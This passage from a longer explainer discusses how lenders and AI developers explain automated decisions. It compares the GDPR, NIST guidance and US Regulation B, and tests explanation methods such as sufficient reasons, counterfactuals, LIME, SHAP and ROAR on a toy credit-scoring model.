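This is partly unavoidable because the framework covers every sector, and an error rate that would be harmless in explanations of film recommendations could be intolerable in explanations of medical advice. A single figure would also be of limited use. The toy lender's rule scores 75% or 80% depending on which applicants the lender includes, and 0% on the one question of what would have happened to this applicant without missed payments.

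The drawback is that an organisation can run the test first and then decide that whatever it scored is good enough. The Playbook offers some protection by suggesting that organisations define acceptable limits for a system's performance and document how they chose their metrics, including those they considered but did not use. Readers of that record can at least ask why the lender dropped a measure. The protection would be stronger if the lender set the limit for its explanations before seeing any results.

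### Language models

The Playbook entry fits scoring models better than language models. Its examples of explanation methods are visualisations, feature importance and extracting a simpler model from a complex one. It does not mention self-explanations or reasoning traces, although its general advice to test for fidelity applies to them too.

NIST released the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), a supplement to the framework for systems that generate text, images and other content, on 26 July 2024. NIST says the profile is meant to help organisations identify the risks specific to generative AI and to propose actions for managing them. Both the profile and the framework are guidance, not law.

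### The revision of the framework

NIST is revising version 1.0. The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 NIST still described the new version as in progress, and no draft appears to have come out by the autumn.

Section 3.5 refers to none of those subjects, so the instruction gives no reason to change it. The section on fairness, which mentions "equality and equity", is more likely to change. The part of the Playbook entry that comes closest to those subjects is the suggestion to report error rates across demographic groups. NIST plans to update the Playbook only after it has revised the framework. According to NIST, the Action Plan also recommends investing in AI interpretability, so the administration does not seem opposed to it. NIST could still rewrite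 more than it has to, so an organisation that relies on section 3.5 should note that it is using version 1.0.

The framework's name may be less settled than its text on explanations. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the Trump administration now refers to AI as "super intelligence". NIST has retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence* (2017, last modified 30 September 2026), but the page still lists the framework as the AI Risk Management Framework.

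### The GDPR and NIST compared

A lender bound by the GDPR could run the tests that NIST suggests and show the results to a data protection authority, but following NIST's guidance would not by itself satisfy the GDPR. The two also apply in different situations. JD Supra, a legal commentary site, compared NIST's principles with the GDPR's duty to give meaningful information and described that duty as covering processing that could constitute profiling. That description is too broad, because profiling alone does not trigger the duty.

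| | GDPR | NIST framework and principles |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding law | Voluntary guidance |
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | An organisation's choice to use the guidance, for any AI system |
| Who explains to whom | The controller to the data subject | The organisation to operators, overseers, users and affected people |
| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, in concise and intelligible form | How the system works and why it gave the output, fitted to the reader and correctly reflecting the system's process |
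| Verification | An authority or court can examine the explanation, but the person has little means of doing so | The organisation tests its own explanations or brings in assessors, with no set threshold |

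## Deciding how much detail is enough

The toy lender could explain its refusal with one sentence about missed payments, the whole points table, or a file that also records where each fact came from and who approved the model. The GDPR requires the explanation to be concise and intelligible, and NIST leaves each organisation to judge how much explanation its system needs. An adequate explanation gives its recipient enough true information for a stated purpose, so no fixed length would suit every case, and the lender has to start with what the recipient wants to do.

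### Different purposes need different facts

To contest the refusal, an applicant needs to know which facts the lender used and where it got them. If the lender has confused her payment record with someone else's, she can find the mistake only by seeing the record. She also needs to know how much the mistake matters, because correcting it would not be enough to get her approved. She would have to dispute something else, such as whether a move ten months ago counts as recent.

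If a rejected loan applicant accepts the facts used in the decision and wants a loan later, she needs to know which changes would get her approved. The sources of the data hardly matter to her.

An engineer looking for a fault needs more detail. Suppose the lender's software records a recent move whenever an applicant leaves the address date blank. A letter that gives a recent move as the reason would be faithful to the model, which did take off 2 points for it, but the fault is in the step before the model. To find it, the engineer needs the original form, the value the software passed to the model, and the version of the software that was running.

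An auditor usually asks about many decisions at once, such as whether the lender approves similar applicants from different ethnic groups at similar rates. Even a long explanation of a single refusal can't answer that, because the question is about thousands of applications.

The guidance by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute sorts this material into six types of explanation. The right-hand column applies them to the toy lender.

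| Type | What it covers | What the toy lender might provide |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in accessible language | Which facts led to the refusal |
| Responsibility | Who develops and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review | The name of the team that reviews refusals |
| Data | The data used in the decision, and the data used to train and test the model | Her payment record and the agency that supplied it |
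| Fairness | Steps taken to avoid bias, and whether the person was treated equitably | Approval rates for different groups |
| Safety and performance | Steps taken to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust | How often approved applicants repay |
| Impact | Steps taken to consider the effects on individuals and society | A study of what happens to people it refuses |

Each of the six types can cover either the process, which is how the organisation designed and governs the system, or the outcome in one case. The ICO does not expect every recipient to get all six. It tells organisations to consider whether they are writing for staff who must pass the explanation on, for the people affected (some of whom may be children or otherwise vulnerable), or for auditors, because each group may need a different level of detail. The ICO's *Part 2* makes clear that the guidance is not a statutory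 code, so this advice is good practice.

The six types work well as a checklist of subjects, but they don't show how much detail to give on each. The ICO says the rationale explanation has two purposes, helping people challenge a decision and helping them change their behaviour. As the example of the mixed-up payment record shows, an applicant who wants to challenge a decision needs facts that an applicant who wants to change their behaviour doesn't need.

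Legislators sometimes decide what an explanation is for. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. A complete list is useful for finding errors, because nobody can tell in advance which item is wrong, but it would be a poor way to tell customers what to change to get a loan.

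### Why this rather than that

An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" doesn't say what they expected instead. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton (not Zachary Lipton, who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) argued that many requests for explanation take the form "Why this rather than that?" He called the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. A good answer cites a cause of the fact with no counterpart in the case of the foil. Such an answer can be short because it leaves out everything the two cases have in common.

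Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) brought this idea into AI research. Miller reviewed work on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and concluded that people ask contrastive questions (why one thing happened rather than another) even when they don't state the alternative. He also found that people rarely want all the causes of an event and expect the explainer to select a few.

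The refused applicant could have at least three foils in mind:

- **Why refused rather than approved?** The answer is whatever would have had to be different for the lender to approve her.
- **Why refused when my neighbour was approved?** Suppose the neighbour also has a steady job and a recent move, but is a long-standing customer with no missed payments, and so scores 1. The answer is the missed payments and the shorter time as a customer. The move drops out because both of them moved.
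- **Why −3 when I scored −1 last year?** If nothing else has changed, the answer is the move.

All three answers come from the same points table, but the move is irrelevant to one and is the entire answer to another. A letter that doesn't state what the decision is being compared with may answer a question the applicant did not ask.

Language models raise the same problem. Suppose a pregnant woman asks one about a headache and it recommends paracetamol. She may wonder why it did not recommend ibuprofen, and the reason could be her pregnancy. Or she may wonder why it did not send her to a doctor, and the reason might be that she described the headache as mild. Telling her that paracetamol relieves headaches, as ibuprofen also does, would answer neither question.

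Because the lender selects which reason to give, it might pick the one that is easiest to defend. A reason therefore needs a definition that does not depend on the lender's preferences.

### Sufficient reasons

Computer scientists took one from logic. Write *f* for the model, *x* for the input it received and *S* for a set of facts from that input. The set *S* is sufficient for the output if

$$f(z) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } z \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on all facts in } S$$

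Once the facts in *S* are fixed, nothing else about the applicant can change the result. A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any fact is removed. It is "smallest" only in this sense, so one output can have several sufficient reasons of different sizes.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche introduced the idea for classifiers in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) and called such sets PI-explanations, after the "prime implicants" of logic. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva call them abductive explanations in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2019).

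In the loan model, anyone can test a set of facts by holding them fixed, giving the applicant the best possible values for everything else, and checking whether she reaches 1 point.

| Facts held fixed | Best score the other facts allow | Is refusal certain? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0 | Yes |
| Recent move, not a long-standing customer | 0 | Yes |
| Recent move | 1 | No |
| Not a long-standing customer | 2 | No |
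| Steady job | 3 | No |

The applicant therefore has two sufficient reasons: her missed payments, and her recent move together with not being a long-standing customer. Her steady job is part of neither, since it counted in her favour.

"We refused you because of your missed payments" is true in the exact sense that the model refuses everyone who has them. Most readers would probably take it to imply "Without them you would have been approved," which is false because the applicant has another sufficient reason for refusal.

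### Reasons that nearly settle the result

Sufficient reasons can be long. For an image classifier, a set of pixels that fixes the output whatever the other pixels are may cover a large part of the image. Text is harder in one respect. The words in *S* must fix the output whatever the rest of the prompt says, even if it includes an instruction to ignore them, so few short passages could be sufficient.

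Researchers therefore relax the definition. Instead of requiring the output to stay the same for every setting of the other facts, they require it to stay the same with at least some probability δ (the Greek letter delta):

$$P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ agrees with } x \text{ on } S\big) \geq \delta$$

If an applicant has moved recently, the model refuses them in 7 of the 8 combinations of the other three facts. The exception is someone with a steady job, a long record as a customer and no missed payments. If the lender sets δ at 85% and counts each combination equally, the recent move qualifies as a reason by itself.

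That is less impressive than it sounds, because the model refuses 12 of the 16 possible applicants. The chance of refusal is already 75% with nothing fixed, so at a δ of 75% the empty set would qualify and the lender would not have to give anyone a reason. The model also refuses 7 of the 8 possible applicants who are not long-standing customers, although not being one does not lower an applicant's score.

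The probability also depends on who applies. Suppose 10% of recent movers have missed payments, 70% have steady jobs, half are long-standing customers, and these facts are independent. Then the lender approves 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 31.5%, of them, and the chance of refusal after a recent move falls from 87.5% to 68.5%. A lender that gives such a reason should also give the probability, the population behind it and the refusal rate without the reason. Otherwise the reader cannot tell whether the fact made much difference.

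### The cost of finding reasons

Checking every possible applicant soon becomes impractical, since thirty yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion combinations. A points model has a shortcut, because the best value for each remaining fact is obvious and adding up the points once gives the answer. A neural network generally has no such shortcut, since whether one input helps can depend on the others. For neural networks in general, even checking that a proposed set is sufficient is coNP-complete, which means that the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case.

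Ignatiev and colleagues' method reduces the number of sets to check. It starts with all the facts and removes them one at a time. After each removal, an automated solver checks whether the remaining facts still guarantee the output. If they don't, the method puts the fact back; otherwise the fact stays out for good. The facts left after one pass are a sufficient reason. The method takes only one check per fact, but each check can be slow, and the solver requires the whole model to be written out as logical constraints.

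The reason the method finds depends on the order in which the lender tries removing facts. If the lender tries removing the applicant's job first, then her customer status, her missed payments and her move, it ends up with missed payments alone. If it tries the missed payments first, it ends up with the recent move and the customer status. Both reasons are correct, but neither run shows that there is another, so a lender that runs the method only once may not know that its explanation is incomplete.

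Small relaxed reasons are even harder to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (2021), Wäldchen and colleagues showed that finding them belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be much harder than checking exact reasons. Removing facts one by one is also less reliable for relaxed reasons, because adding a fact can lower the probability of the same output. Given a recent move, the model refuses in 7 of the 8 combinations of the other facts, but given a recent move and a steady job, it refuses in only 3 of 4.

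In practice, an organisation explaining a large network will often have to estimate probabilities by sampling inputs. It can then report that it found no exception among the inputs it tried, but this doesn't guarantee that none exists.

### Counterfactual explanations

Sufficient reasons describe what kept the result in place, but an applicant who wants a loan next year needs to know what would have changed it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed giving people this information directly in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it denied him a loan because his annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered him one if his income had been £45,000.

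Formally, the method looks for a changed input *x′* that gives the wanted output *y′* while staying as close as possible to the original input *x*:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term measures how far the new output is from the target, and the second, *d*, is the distance between the two inputs. The weight λ rises until the new output is close enough to the target. For yes-or-no facts, the simplest distance is the number of facts that change.

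No single change would have got the applicant her loan.

| Change | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 0 | Refused |
| No recent move | −1 | Refused |
| Long-standing customer | −2 | Refused |
| No recent move, long-standing customer | 0 | Refused |
| No missed payments, no recent move | 2 | Approved |
| No missed payments, long-standing customer | 1 | Approved |

She has to clear the missed payments and also either undo the move or become a long-standing customer. Both options change two facts, so the simple distance doesn't favour either. If the lender gave the facts different weights in *d*, the method would return one option and she might never hear of the other. Wachter and her co-authors recognised that one counterfactual may not be enough and suggested offering several.

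The choice also matters for contesting the decision. Suppose the lender sends only "no missed payments, long-standing customer". This counterfactual is true but does not mention the recent move. If the lender recorded that move by mistake, the applicant has no reason to suspect the error.

The two successful pairs also follow from the two sufficient reasons. To reverse the refusal, she has to change at least one fact in each sufficient reason, because any reason left intact would still guarantee a refusal. For the first reason, she has to clear the missed payments, and for the second, she has to change either her move or her customer status. *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska, Asher and Marques-Silva, 2020) shows that, in general, the smallest sets of facts whose change can reverse an output are exactly the smallest sets that include at least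 one fact from every sufficient reason.

The main argument for giving all the reasons is that a lender with the complete list can work out every set of changes that would reverse the refusal. If the letter leaves out one reason, the applicant may make the changes it seems to call for and be refused again.

A counterfactual can be true but useless as advice. A loan applicant can't act on "Had you been born ten years earlier," though it might show her that she has grounds for a complaint. If a search or a language model produced the counterfactual, the lender also has to check it against the scoring model.

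### Principal reasons under Regulation B

American lenders have to select reasons every time they refuse credit. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes a passage that gives two purposes for the duty to state reasons. Creditors who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate, and rejected applicants learn where they fall short.

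The reasons must be specific. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* says a lender cannot just tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. "You scored −3 and needed 1" would therefore not be enough.

Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. It must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help her.

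Sample forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* list common reasons for denying credit, such as "length of employment" and "bankruptcy". If none of these is the factor the lender used, ticking the closest one is not enough. For example, a lender that counts only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would be inaccurate.

A lender can pick the principal reasons from a scoring system by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with an average and reporting the largest shortfalls. The commentary allows the average to be taken over either applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or all applicants. The table applies both methods to the toy lender, counting each possible applicant once. Two kinds of applicant score exactly 1.

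| Fact | Her points | Average at the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all sixteen | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −3 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Recent move | −2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Long-standing customer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steady job | +2 | 1 | None | 1 | None |

Missed payments rank first under both methods. The recent move and the customer status tie for second under one method and rank second and third under the other. A notice listing these three would be accurate, stay below four reasons, and include every fact in either sufficient reason.

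The list would not tell the applicant how the reasons combine. She could think that addressing any one of them would be enough, or that she has to address all three. The commentary makes this worse because it doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against her, so the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Lists like this are fairly good at exposing discrimination, because they show what the lender looks at, but they are less good at showing an applicant how to qualify next time.

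### What remains of the CFPB's guidance on AI

The CFPB withdrew two circulars on AI credit decisions on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In the first, from 2022, the CFPB confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms. In Circular 2023-03, it added that lenders using AI may not rely on the sample checklists if the reasons listed there don't accurately identify the principal reasons.

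The CFPB explained the withdrawal in a Federal Register notice (2025). It wanted to issue guidance only where guidance is necessary and reduces compliance burdens, it was cutting back enforcement, and it did not think anyone's reliance on the old guidance justified keeping it. The notice covers dozens of documents on many subjects and does not single out the AI circulars as wrong. The CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

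The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, and the main points of both circulars remain in the commentary and the notes to the sample forms. The CFPB has since amended the regulation, effective 21 July 2026. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, lists three subjects of the amendments, none of which is statements of reasons: disparate impact (policies that are neutral as written but harm a protected group), discouraging people from applying, and special purpose credit programmes.

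A lender that uses a neural network therefore still owes a refused applicant specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB is less likely to act against a lender that doesn't provide them, since the agency has said in a notice that it will limit its enforcement to what statute requires. According to the same notice, states and other federal regulators share authority over many of these companies.

### When to stop

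The loan model suggests a rule for deciding how much to write. State the contrast. Give every reason that would have been sufficient independently, or say that there are others. Stop when more detail would not change what the recipient can do. For the applicant who wants a loan in future, the lender could write:

> We refused your application for two reasons, each of which was enough on its own. First, you have missed payments. Second, you moved recently and are not a long-standing customer. We would have approved you if you had no missed payments and either had not moved recently or had been a long-standing customer, assuming you still had a steady job.

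The last sentence is there because her job affects what she can do about the refusal, even though it wasn't a reason for it. If she clears the missed payments and waits until the move is no longer recent, but loses her job in the meantime, she will score 0.

The letter leaves out the points because they would not help her. These sentences are already enough to work out the model's output for everyone with a steady job. An engineer would need the points, and someone contesting the decision would need the sources of the data and someone to contact for a review. "What the recipient can do" includes complaining, so a lender cannot leave out a reason just because she cannot change it. If the model had counted her age, for example, the lender would have to tell her.

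Some omissions do much more harm than others, and such a rule forbids only the harmful ones. Leaving out the size of the deduction for missed payments does this applicant no harm, but leaving out the second reason could delay her by months and lead to a second refusal. This difference is a reply to the objection that every short explanation misleads, which is similar to Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that explanations always leave something out.

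Saying that other reasons exist is a weaker protection. It keeps her from assuming that clearing her arrears will be enough, but it doesn't tell her what would be. A lender should use it only when a full list is impractical, which can be true even for a simple model. Suppose a model uses twenty yes-or-no facts and refuses anyone with ten or more against them. An applicant with fifteen adverse facts has 3,003 sufficient reasons, one for each way of choosing ten from fifteen. That is too many to list, but the lender could write, "Ten of these facts are enough for a refusal, and fifteen apply to you, so at least six would have to change." A summary of the pattern can therefore be complete even when a full list is impractical. A large neural network may have no pattern that simple, and then the lender has to admit that its list is partial.

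The opposite objection is that people don't read full explanations. The CFPB's advice against giving more than four reasons reflects this worry, as does the Court of Justice's refusal to accept a complex formula as an explanation. Finding out how much people read and understand takes a trial with real readers. The objection applies most to full descriptions of a system. The letter above gives all the reasons in five sentences, and the lender can keep the data sources and the model's history in a separate document for anyone who asks.

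The two objections conflict when the complete reasons are long and have no simple pattern. The lender then has to shorten the explanation, and it should cut background before reasons. If it has to cut reasons as well, it should keep those relevant to what the recipient wants to do and say that it has left others out. An explanation that presents one true reason as the only one is the most likely to leave her with a false belief.

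## Testing explanations by changing the input

The toy lender can check every sentence of its letter because it can run its model on all sixteen possible applicants. With a larger model, a tester has to choose which parts of the input to change and what to put in their place. If the explanation is a feature attribution, the person who produced it had to make the same two choices first, and they can change the attribution even for a model with four inputs.

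### LIME

The two best-known attribution methods both work by altering the input and recording what happens to the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which builds a simple imitation of the model that only has to be accurate near one input. To explain how a classifier labelled a piece of text, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words missing and runs the classifier on each copy. It then looks for a weighted sum of a few words that best reproduces the classifier's outputs, and counts the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the attribution. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

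$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the original model, *x* is the input, *z* is an altered copy, and *z′* records which parts of the input the copy still contains. The factor π gives less weight to copies further from *x*, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of words.

In one example, Ribeiro and his co-authors explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. They confirmed the problem in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were labelled "atheism".

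If LIME removes facts from the loan application by setting them to absent, it recovers their points exactly: +2 for the job, −3 for the missed payments and −2 for the move. This works because the score is itself a weighted sum. If a model curves sharply even close to the input, there may be no weighted sum that fits it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. A poor fit is a reason to discard the explanation.

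The choice of parts also limits what LIME can find. For images, it switches patches of similar pixels on and off, so it can't explain why a model would label every sepia photograph "retro".

### SHAP and the Shapley formula

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine revealing the applicant's facts one at a time. Before any fact is known, the best guess at the output is the average over all applicants. Each fact gets credit for how much the guess changes when it is revealed, and SHAP averages this credit over every possible order. The result for fact *i* is its Shapley value:

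$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*F* is the set of all the facts, and *S* is a set of facts that might come before *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the facts in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest vary.

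Suppose each of the four traits is present in half the population, independently of the others. The average score is then −1. Missed payments lower the average applicant's score by 1.5 points and this applicant's by 3, so revealing them lowers the guess by 1.5, whatever order the traits are revealed in. The table gives the other values, and its last column applies the same formula to the refusal instead of the score.

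| Fact | Points | SHAP for the score | SHAP for the refusal (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | +2 | +1 | −5.2 |
| Not a long-standing customer | 0 | −0.5 | +7.3 |
| Missed payments | −3 | −1.5 | +15.6 |
| Recent move | −2 | −1 | +7.3 |
| Starting value | 0 | −1 | 75% |
| Final value | −3 | −3 | 100% |

The order matters for the refusal. Missed payments add 25 percentage points if they come first, but nothing after the move and the customer status, because those two facts already make refusal certain. The move and the customer status get equal credit for the refusal even though the move counts twice as much in the score. Both columns are correct, so anyone reporting an attribution needs to name the output it explains. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly warns that if someone fits LIME to a classifier's raw scores, the weights no longer describe changes in the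 classifier's reported probabilities.

Each SHAP value for the score is the applicant's Regulation B shortfall from the average of all sixteen applicants, with the sign reversed. A lender that ranks its principal reasons by these shortfalls is already using SHAP on a linear model.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given rule for removing parts of the input, only Shapley values have these three properties: the attributions add up to the output, a missing part gets zero, and a part's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before in every situation. They also found weights that make LIME's procedure return Shapley values. The proof is a good reason to prefer SHAP to an arbitrary formula, but it doesn't establish how parts should be removed or whether a Shapley value is what the recipient asked for.

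SHAP also takes a lot of computation, since each extra fact doubles the number of sets to consider. Software therefore estimates the values from samples, often by varying the missing facts independently of the known ones. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), which compares attributions on language models, describes SHAP as rigorous but slow and LIME as faster but somewhat less precise.

### Deleting what the explanation cites

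If an explanation names the parts of the input that mattered, removing those parts should change the output, and keeping only those parts should preserve it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two ideas into scores for text classifiers. Write *m*(*x*) for the probability the model gives to its original output, and *r* for the part of the input that the explanation cites:

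$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency score} = m(x) - m(r)$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score.

The loan model gives the applicant a 0.982 probability of refusal. If the lender cites only her missed payments, a tester removes them from the input and runs the model again. The probability falls to 0.731. This drop of 0.251 is the explanation's comprehensiveness.

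| Facts removed (set to absent) | Probability of refusal | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.731 | 0.251 |
| Recent move | 0.881 | 0.101 |
| Steady job | 0.998 | −0.016 |
| Missed payments and recent move | 0.269 | 0.713 |

A drop of 0.251 means little without a comparison. Removing one of the four facts at random would lower the probability by 0.084 on average, so the missed payments matter more than a random fact. But removing them and the move together lowers it by 0.713, about twice the sum of the separate effects, and only the joint removal reverses the decision. A tester who removes one fact at a time will underrate any reason when another can support the same decision in its absence.

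DeYoung and colleagues also included a random control. They removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and averaged the results, so that the score would not depend on one cut-off. They compared LIME, gradients (how much the output responds to a tiny change in each word) and attention weights on seven datasets. On movie reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random words. On the same reviews, attention was more plausible than LIME, because it better matched the passages that people had marked as evidence, but it did worse on this test of faithfulness.

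### The baseline

A tester can easily delete a word from a text, but a loan application always has some value for each fact. To keep only the missed payments, the tester must replace the other three facts with substitute values, called the baseline.

| Baseline for the other three facts | Probability of refusal | Sufficiency score of missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| All absent | 0.982 | 0 |
| Averaged over all eight combinations | 0.934 | 0.048 |
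| Most favourable values | 0.731 | 0.251 |

The missed payments look like a perfect explanation with the first baseline, but with the last, a quarter of the probability seems to come from elsewhere. "Absent" isn't a neutral value, because having no job is the worst value for that fact and having no recent move is the best. The decision is refusal under all three baselines, as it must be when the missed payments are a sufficient reason.

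The baseline, like the foil in a contrastive question, sets what the applicant is compared with. Using SHAP's usual baseline explains why she scored below the average applicant, while using a baseline with all traits absent explains why she scored differently from someone with none of them. Before seeing the results, a lender should choose the baseline that fits the question it wants to answer.

For images, testers often use a plain black or grey image as the baseline for comparison, which can make an explanation miss important parts of the picture. Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, scores each pixel by multiplying its difference from the baseline by the model's average sensitivity to that pixel along a path from the baseline to the actual image. With a black baseline, that difference is zero for any black pixel, so every pixel of a perfectly black beetle would score zero, even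 if the classifier had recognised the beetle by its colour.

### Unnatural inputs and retraining

Removing part of an input can also create something unlike the model's training data, such as a photograph with parts greyed out. If the output changes, the removed part may have mattered, or the model may handle such images badly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They took a classifier with 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with an average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the original classifier's accuracy fell mainly because the altered pictures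 were unlike those it was trained on.

In their remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), testers delete the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest in every training and test picture. They then train new classifiers from scratch and measure how far accuracy falls. If the attribution method is good, accuracy should fall steeply. In an artificial dataset with 4 informative inputs out of 16, even the worst possible ranking seemed to do well without retraining, because accuracy fell quickly whichever inputs the testers removed. With retraining, accuracy with that ranking held until they had removed all 12 useless inputs.

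On three sets of photographs, three popular methods (gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation) did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, did much better. It is not entirely clear what the popular methods failed at, because the retrained classifier is a different model from the one they were explaining.

Suppose the toy lender also receives a credit agency's risk grade, which its model ignores, and the grade worsens whenever someone misses a payment. If a tester deletes the missed payments and retrains, the new model can use the grade instead and stay nearly as accurate. ROAR would then make missed payments look unimportant, although the original model took off 3 points for them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the model and that redundant inputs are a problem, and they recommend deleting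 different amounts of the input to detect redundancy. *GANMEX* (2020) goes further and argues that ROAR mainly shows how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed that a method can improve its ROAR score without describing the model any better. They blurred attribution maps with a standard filter that has no access to the model or the picture, so it cannot add information about either. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant designed to fix some of ROAR's problems. ROAR seems to give better scores to maps that remove solid blocks. On photographs of birds, deleting a random half of the pixels left the retrained classifier with 71% accuracy, but deleting one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%, even though neither deletion depends on the model.

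ROAR is therefore a poor test of what a lender tells an applicant, which is a claim about the model that refused her. A better test keeps that model and replaces the deleted facts with values that real applicants have in similar combinations. A developer who can still train the model could instead train it on inputs with parts removed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes counting a removal test as valid only if the model's training included inputs with parts removed in the same way, so the tester doesn't need a second model. This doesn't help someone who has to explain another company's finished model.

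### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods without deleting anything. In the test described earlier, they replaced a classifier's learned parameters with random numbers to see whether an explanation method depends on the model. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a photograph of a coat could be labelled "shoe". A network can memorise such labels, and theirs reached over 95% accuracy on the training data, but it does no better than chance on new pictures. If a method produces similar heat maps for this network and a properly trained one, the heat maps cannot be showing the relationship between pictures and labels that the properly trained network learned.

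Plain gradients also changed substantially in this test. The maps from Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of the object, and someone judging by eye could have mistaken them for maps of a working classifier. But the signs of the numbers had changed, so pixels that had counted for a label might now count against it. In the test with random parameters, the correlation between the signed maps dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Testers should compare the numbers as well as the pictures.

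*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of these tests depends on the pictures. When a photograph has one prominent object, a method may highlight that object for both a trained and a random network. The paper uses pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these, Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, highlighted the right object and produced a visibly different map for a random network. The original failure therefore shows that nobody can rely on the method for ordinary photographs without checking, but it doesn't show that the method's maps are unrelated to the model in every setting.

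Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. A method that reversed the sign of every attribution would pass, because its output would still respond to any change in the parameters, but it would present the applicant's missed payments as having helped her.

### When methods disagree

People who use attribution methods often run several and compare them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always compared methods, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, and looked instead at whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs. One recalled that a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

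The simplest of the paper's six measures is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. When *k* is 3, this share is two thirds for the SHAP columns in the table above, which explain the score and the refusal. Both columns include the missed payments and the move, but the third feature is the job in one and the customer status in the other. Both are correct, and they use the same method, model and applicant, but they explain different outputs. A tester should therefore check that two explanations cover the same output and use the same baseline before concluding that one method is wrong.

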